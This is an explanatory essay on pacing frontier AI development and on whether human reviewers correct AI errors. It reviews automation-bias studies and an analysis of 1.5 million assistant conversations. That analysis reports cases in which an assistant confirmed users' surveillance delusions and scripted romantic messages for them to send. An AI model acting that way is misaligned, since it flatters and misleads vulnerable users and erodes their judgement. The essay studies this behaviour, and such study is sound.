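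AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter responding to this problem, on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories want the option of a slowdown, with support from a third party if one is needed.

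The signatories included the chief scientists of several companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. But by one count, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn, signatories made up only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including its DeepMind laboratory.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too soft. He welcomed its admission that society might need more time. But he expected human security measures to be useless once recursive self-improvement began in earnest, and doubted that stronger oversight would solve the problem. On this view, a slowdown helps only if development stops before systems reach that stage.

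### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

The evaluators matter because they could make the other steps verifiable. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the plan would give them desks, passes and company computers, and let them publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Competitors would also need a waiver from US antitrust law to coordinate, since the law normally discourages rivals from agreeing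 to hold back a product.

Amodei now supports slowing AI development, though he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous behaviour from earlier models because they were too weak, whereas current ones offer plenty to study. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks, submit their models to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI can help improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress overall. Common Dreams reports that the government could block unsafe models and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The plan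 therefore combines a coordinated slowdown with conditional pauses. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed the initial training of its next model until January, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

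Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would let one new model help build the next at most about four times a year. A 60-day wait would allow six rounds, and a 14-day wait 26. But the rule would not limit how much more capable the model becomes in each round, and older models could keep working during the wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects in Common Dreams' report that progress could still accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that approving models one at a time could legitimise dangerous work, because nobody knows how to measure a model's future dangers reliably.

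On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It would give companies a common scale, but it does not directly measure how dangerous a model is.

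### Who would do the checking

EU ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltan Tanach, said the EU should initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* (2026). Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories. France's digital minister wanted Europe to help shape safety frameworks, while Germany's stressed that Europe had to catch up with the leading developers.

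The most practical suggestion came from Greece's minister, Dimitris Papastergiou. He proposed letting the EU's AI Office use the computing power of the publicly supported AI Factories to test safeguards without relying on companies' assurances, according to the Greek news report *Παπαστεργίου* (Newsit). Any of the three proposals would need similar independent testing. But the ministers were discussing cooperation on safety, and a pact on safety standards need not slow AI development.

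### The main reply to a slowdown

Limits on AI might themselves take power away from most people, because whoever enforces them would decide which models exist and who may use them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) arguing that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He also expects rules for the largest companies to let those companies shut out newcomers. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light rules, but permit systems do tend to favour firms that can afford lawyers.

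Supporters of regulation can reply that an unregulated race also concentrates power, in whichever company wins, and that a regulator is at least accountable to courts and elected politicians. This argument is convincing only if the public can see what the regulator does, which secret security testing could make difficult.

Other critics doubt the danger. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern in Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement. He said progress might or might not speed up. Anthropic also benefits from looking responsible. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but said the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that Anthropic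 "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

A slowdown would also leave many existing problems unsolved, because it is aimed mainly at takeover and other catastrophes. A ban on superintelligence would not give the benefits clerk more than 15 seconds for each application, or stop today's chat assistants from flattering their users. A slowdown could give institutions more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but they would still have to act.

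### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society but remains a tool that people can control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building around it.

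Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite software that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. They expect such experiences to make organisations cautious where errors could do serious harm. That caution gives regulators, courts and professional bodies time to learn from small failures.

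Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. An AI system that can write a perfect bank transfer cannot move money unless someone gives it access to an account. Organisations can limit what a system is allowed to do, monitor it, audit it and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They expect much human work to shift towards this kind of control. They think businesses will often keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation should strengthen this incentive.

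On policy, they mainly disagree with attempts to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a resilient society would respond to AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters and bank security instead of trying to stop every model from writing a persuasive message. If one defence fails, others remain. Restricting AI to a few approved companies would make everyone depend on those companies and their regulator.

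Because nobody knows how AI will develop, they favour policies that would help in many possible futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The AI Act shows how hard it is to write broad rules early. The European Commission's 2021 proposal barely dealt with general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. But this also shows that lawmakers can correct an early law. Without one, people harmed in the meantime may have less protection.

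In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. That November they wrote an article with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do roughly everything people can do with their minds, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived within a few years. They also agreed that companies should not let AI systems make important decisions or control critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for a secret acceleration of AI research. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon such systems will arrive and how quickly they will spread.

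The strongest reply is that AI companies can adopt a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change, so slow adoption elsewhere can't be counted on to slow AI development. As Nolan notes, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. That does not prove that research is speeding up by the same amount, since people still choose projects and check results.

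Slow adoption is also weak protection against gradual disempowerment, which could happen through the spread of AI from one institution to the next. Personal use can have effects much sooner, since someone who asks a chat assistant what to say to their partner can follow its advice the same evening.

### The US government's case for competitiveness

The US government has also argued for lighter rules, but mainly because it wants American companies to lead the world in AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and called for a minimally burdensome national standard.

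The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also requested a proposal for a federal law to override conflicting state rules, except in certain areas, such as child safety. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the effect depends on courts, Congress and how states respond to the funding threat. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

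The argument for a national standard is reasonable, since a small company that sells hiring software in every state may spend money on fifty legal reviews that it could have spent on testing. But a national standard helps only if it contains useful protections. Overriding state laws before Congress has passed a replacement would leave a gap in regulation and remove some of the local experiments and reporting duties that resilience depends on. The scholars' argument therefore does not support the government's policy as a whole.

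On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

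A voluntary audit could help, since an auditor may find a problem that managers missed. But a company under pressure from rivals can weaken a voluntary safeguard once the safeguard becomes expensive. Amodei noted in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but he still asked for legislation.

At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November, European leaders also called for more investment in AI, and the European Commission's president said that seven planned computing centres should mobilise about €30 billion, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The leaders discussed safety too, but left AI governance to a further discussion in February 2027.

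### What each view predicts

The views lead to different, testable expectations. Supporters have not made an explicit forecast on every point, so some entries below are inferred from their arguments.

| View | Human oversight | User behaviour | Compliance | Collective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Works if reviewers have time, information and authority | Good design helps people keep their judgement and skills | Needs pressure from outside the company | Improves if affected people take part in design |
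| Ethical regulation | Legal duties make it more reliable | Bans and disclosure reduce manipulation | Improves when authorities can impose penalties | Rights and audits help protect it |
| Protecting individuals is not enough | May work in single cases | People delegate more as AI improves | Full compliance would not solve the problem | Weakens as institutions need people less |
| Slowing AI | Fails as systems outpace people | Matters less than what developers build | Companies race unless someone verifies limits | Could be lost suddenly |
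| AI as normal technology | Works with audits, monitoring and limited permissions | People adopt AI cautiously where errors are costly | Business incentives help, but some rules are needed | Lasts if institutions adapt |
| Competitiveness | Company controls and light national rules are enough | People benefit from faster access | Voluntary promises and one national standard work better than many state laws | Depends on keeping a lead over rival states |

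## Can human reviewers correct an AI system's mistakes?

Most of the designs and laws described so far assume that decisions improve when a person checks an AI system's output. Whether this is true depends on how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

### When review adds mistakes

Suppose benefits software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 (5%) of them wrong. A caseworker reviews every decision. She corrects 200 (40%) of the mistakes and misses the other 300. She also overrules 285 (3%) of the 9,500 correct decisions, which creates new mistakes. The office ends up with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than it would have had without the review.

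In general, if a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs, the final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

In the example this is 3% + 2.85% = 5.85%. Review doesn't change the number of mistakes when the reviewer corrects as many as she introduces, so that *ed* = (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens when *f* = *ed*/(1 − *e*), which here is 0.02/0.95, or about 2.1%. If she overturns a larger share of the correct decisions than that, the office would make fewer mistakes without her.

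If software has a 5% error rate, a reviewer must be at least 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one to avoid adding more errors than she corrects. The ratio is 4 for a 20% error rate and 99 for a 1% error rate. A reviewer who improves a poor system could therefore make a good one worse without changing how she works.

A high rate of overruling is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are correcting mistakes. If an AI system made the wrong decision 5% of the time, a reviewer who reversed one decision in ten at random would look independent but would raise the error rate to 14%.

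The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, but often they aren't equally bad. Suppose wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, and the caseworker can overturn only refusals. Her corrections then get eligible families their payments, while her mistakes only cost the office money. With the same *e* and *d*, she could overturn about 10.5% of the correct decisions before she did more harm than good.

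### What the early evidence showed

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that most research gave no reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably.

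An agency can avoid a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. When reviewers could use their own judgment, the results were mixed at best. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of a system's advice, a common part of "meaningful" oversight, sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

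Green's evidence predates current language models, and much of it comes from criminal justice, where judges may have goals that a risk score doesn't measure. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may be making a different value judgement rather than a prediction error.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

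The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance. One of the experiments illustrates this with two tasks on which the AI was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

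Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is a problem for oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to correct it.

### What has changed with language models

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share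 almost no studies and reach the same conclusion.

Trials with doctors fit the pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial did not show that doctors with AI did better than AI alone.

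*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the review formula. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 exam-style questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* was about 34%. They reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, so *f* was about 10%. The final error rate was therefore 17.4%, which is far lower than the doctors' rate without CORA but higher than CORA's own 12.5%.

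These experiments differ slightly from legal oversight because the doctors used advice to reach their own answers rather than checking a decision that would otherwise take effect. In both cases, though, a person has to decide whether to accept the system's output.

### Automation bias

A reviewer can miss a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow the software's advice when that advice is wrong. Automation bias can cause both mistakes, even in experts.

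*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The effect may not be as large in real clinics, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

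Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025, of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes.

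Patel, who writes the newsletter AI-Rx, reports that doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. He describes this gap as a reduction from exposure to AI, which is misleading because both groups had AI. The trial shows how much flawed advice can lower doctors' scores, but not whether they would have done better without AI.

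*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all gave experts a task from their own field. Some of the bias in experiments may therefore come from participants who had little reason to check the AI's output.

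*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's output in only 0.6% of observations, and adopted a wrong answer from it in 0.2%. These results are reassuring about the product, but they are weaker evidence of the pathologists' ability to catch mistakes, because the percentages include all the observations in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 1% of observations, for example, 0.2% would mean that the pathologists had adopted one in five of its mistakes.

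### Fair and discriminatory advice

The EU relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. Before the AI Act's oversight rules took effect, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does so in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

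Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each pair they would hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. A third had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

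The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Despite the warning, the generic model shifted their choices against women and Italians. Without AI, their choices had favoured women. The fair model reduced this gender bias but not bias by nationality.

The professionals often rejected the model's advice. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. But they were no more likely to reject the advice when it was discriminatory. A reviewer like this has similar values of *d* and *f*, and so makes an accurate system worse.

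HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people deferred more to AI. Participants chose whom to interview from a pool that included four equally qualified candidates, and their choices mirrored the racial bias that researchers had built into simulated AI recommendations. The two experiments found different levels of deference to AI, but in both, having a person make the final choice did not prevent discrimination.

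### Making reviewers think first

If people accept an AI's advice too quickly, a design could make them stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

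When the AI was wrong, participants working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs raised the 8% to 27%, still well below what people achieved alone.

Across all questions, however, participants scored 56% with immediate explanations and 57% with forcing designs. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to about 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people doubt the AI even when it was right.

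| Case | System's error rate (*e*) | Mistakes put right (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined benefits office | 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, immediate explanation | 25% | 8% | 28% | 44% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing | 25% | 27% | 33% | 43% |

The benefits were also uneven. Participants had to find the ingredient and choose a good replacement. On this full task, only those who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from forcing when the AI was wrong.

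Later work gives little reason to rely on thinking prompts (cognitive forcing) alone. The doctors in the CORA study always committed to an answer before they saw the system's, one of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested, but they still turned a tenth of its correct answers into wrong ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a controlled trial that found cognitive forcing ineffective against bias in diagnostic reasoning.

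### What makes review work better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organisation can change all three.

Giving reviewers independent information is probably the most valuable improvement, because it lets them find mistakes without becoming suspicious of everything. A caseworker who can phone an employer may discover that the software misread a payslip. If she sees only the software's score and the data behind it, she is mostly guessing whether to believe the score.

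Evidence that the AI system selects is a poor substitute for independent evidence. Chanda and colleagues examined cases in which a doctor first had the right answer and CORA then gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the citations were not assigned at random, but a citation can look like a second opinion even though it comes from the system under review.

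Checking an AI system's output should also be easier than redoing the work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the output was easier than solving the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, likewise reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to check. For example, a reviewer can easily check an income figure that links to the relevant line on a payslip, but checking a list of 40 weighted factors is no easier than making the decision again.

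Reviewers need time to use such information, though extra time doesn't help if they have nothing to look up. In the carbohydrate experiment, a 30-second wait worked about as well as the other forcing designs, but none solved the problem.

Authority is necessary for the same reason, but it is also not enough. Green points out that judges already had full authority to overrule risk scores and often used it badly. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A bank could give such a person an override button and see no change, because they also need a manager who wants them to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

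The professionals also complained that they never found out whether their decisions were right, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Without feedback, a caseworker can't learn, for example, that she catches most misread payslips but wrongly overrules the AI on half the claims from self-employed people. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

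Knowing where the system is weak may help even if the reviewer gets no better at judging claims. Suppose the benefits office discovers that half of the software's 500 mistakes fall among 1,000 claims with irregular income, and sends only those claims to the caseworker. She still corrects 40% of the mistakes she sees and spoils 3% of the correct decisions, so she corrects 100 mistakes and makes about 23. The office ends up with about 423 wrong decisions, instead of the 585 it had when she reviewed every claim. It does better with a tenth of the reviewing because a quarter of the decisions she sees are wrong, instead of one in twenty.

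The evidence on language models points in the same direction. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across experiments, so other differences between them might explain it. Their 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned separate parts of a task in advance.

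*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, shows doctors a language model's overall accuracy and a colour-coded signal of its confidence in each case. Such signals can direct attention to doubtful answers, provided that the model is rarely both confident and wrong.

### Who takes the blame

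The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects those who designed, sold or bought the system.

Green describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called the arrest the result of sloppy investigative work and said the software had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective should have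 checked the match, but he did not create the conditions that made a wrong arrest likely.

An organisation can describe an algorithm in ways that let it later credit the software for good results and blame human reviewers for bad ones. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers should get, but when people objected, it described the algorithm as merely a second opinion that staff had to review.

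Blame can also make review less accurate. If the benefits office punishes a caseworker for wrongly overruling the software, but never for wrongly agreeing with it, she has good reason to approve everything it recommends. If the office punishes only the mistakes she lets through, she may overrule the software too often.

### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human oversight can accept all this evidence and still want a person involved, because correcting individual mistakes is only one of oversight's purposes. *Better together*, an article on oversight in the EU's AI Act, also connects oversight with accountability and empathy. A claimant may want someone to listen to her and take responsibility for the answer, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

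Appeals are also more promising than routine checks. The claimant can bring evidence the software never had, such as a letter from her landlord. And if people who receive wrong decisions are more likely to appeal, the reviewer sees a higher share of mistakes, so she can overturn more decisions before doing harm. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal.

The power to stop a system matters most when something changes. Suppose a faulty update raises the benefits software's error rate from 5% to 40%. The same caseworker, still correcting 40% of mistakes and spoiling 3% of correct decisions, would bring it down to 25.8%. If she noticed the sudden increase and had the software switched off, she would prevent many more mistakes. Her reviews slightly increase errors on ordinary days, but they would reduce errors overall if the software were faulty on more than about one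 day in 18, even without counting the chance that she has it switched off.

An office could get the same protection with less work by auditing a random sample of decisions each day and giving the auditor the power to halt the software. The defence therefore supports having people who can intervene, but not necessarily having someone review every decision.

Green would go further and replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the caseworker. It would also give people more collective control than reviewing single claims does, because citizens could reject a system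 even if it worked as intended.

### A field trial that could settle the question

Laboratory studies can't show how well a caseworker reviews real claims after months of seeing mostly correct AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* shows that researchers can run randomised trials in ordinary clinics. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help in consultations and the notes of doctors who didn't, which suggests that those with the chatbot weren't simply copying it. But this similarity doesn't show how often doctors catch the chatbot's mistakes.

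A benefits agency could measure that directly. It would record the software's proposed decision on every claim before a caseworker saw it, then record the final decision. Independent experts would later re-examine a random sample of claims without knowing either decision. Comparing the three answers would give *e*, *d* and *f*. No claimant would be deprived of human review.

The agency would also randomly assign claims to different kinds of review. One group would get the usual quick check. Another would go to caseworkers with more time, access to outside information and monthly feedback. In a third, caseworkers would see only the types of claim the software is known to handle badly, plus a random sample of the rest. The software's decisions on the remaining claims in that group would take effect without human review, so the agency could test this arrangement only where the law allows it.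 The experts would have to include claims that nobody appealed, or the trial would miss the people least able to complain.

With the error rates in the opening example, the experts would need to re-examine about 5,000 claims for an 80% chance of detecting that review was doing net harm. Comparing several kinds of review would require more claims. The trial should run for at least a year, because reviewers' attention may fade, and it should record how serious each mistake was and how long caseworkers took to notice a fault. Researchers could measure that delay by inserting artificial faults, as long as someone corrected the affected decisions before they reached a claimant.

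If the quick check corrected more harm than it caused, current oversight rules would be much better supported than they are now. If only the better-equipped caseworkers corrected more harm than they caused, regulators would have grounds to require specific working conditions rather than just a competent person. If none of the groups outperformed the software alone, the agency would do better to spend the money on audits, appeals and better software.

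## Can design preserve judgement and skill when users prefer to defer?

A benefits office can decide how its caseworkers use software, but no one decides this for a person who asks a chat assistant whether to leave their partner. That person may want an answer more than help thinking it through, so a design that protects users' judgement has to compete with designs that simply please them.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

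Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. AI models rather than people read the conversations, to protect privacy. A small model first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly an issue, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user meant harm. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for three kinds of potential distortion. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them.

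The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
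| Action | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Even a small share of conversations can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Rates also differed widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all Claude use, which partly explains the low overall rate.

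In one group of severe cases, users described technical glitches or remarks at work as signs that someone was watching them. The assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users came back with more elaborate suspicions. In another group, the assistant wrote romantic messages word for word for users to send, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Users mostly asked for these verdicts and scripts, and seldom pushed back.

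The potential for distortion and signs of actual harm were more common when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The people most likely to defer may therefore be the ones bad advice would hurt most.

### Potential harm, actual harm and the trend

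These ratings measure the potential for harm more than harm itself. Someone who asks for a break-up message and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what they meant. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and for action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). They found none for value judgements. Some users who had sent messages the assistant wrote said afterwards "it wasn't me".

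These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the assistant, and people who still hold a false belief won't report it as false. The true amount of harm could be well above the observed cases or well below the potential ones.

The ratings are also rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

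Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, who designed and ran the whole analysis. Anthropic's models also rated the conversations, which were themselves with Anthropic's models. The company published results unfavourable to its product, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could test other assistants. Until someone tests those assistants, the rates apply only to Claude.

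Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics.

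The cause is unknown. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over months, whereas a model is released on a single day. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The people who give ratings may also have changed. For example, as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain about bad code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

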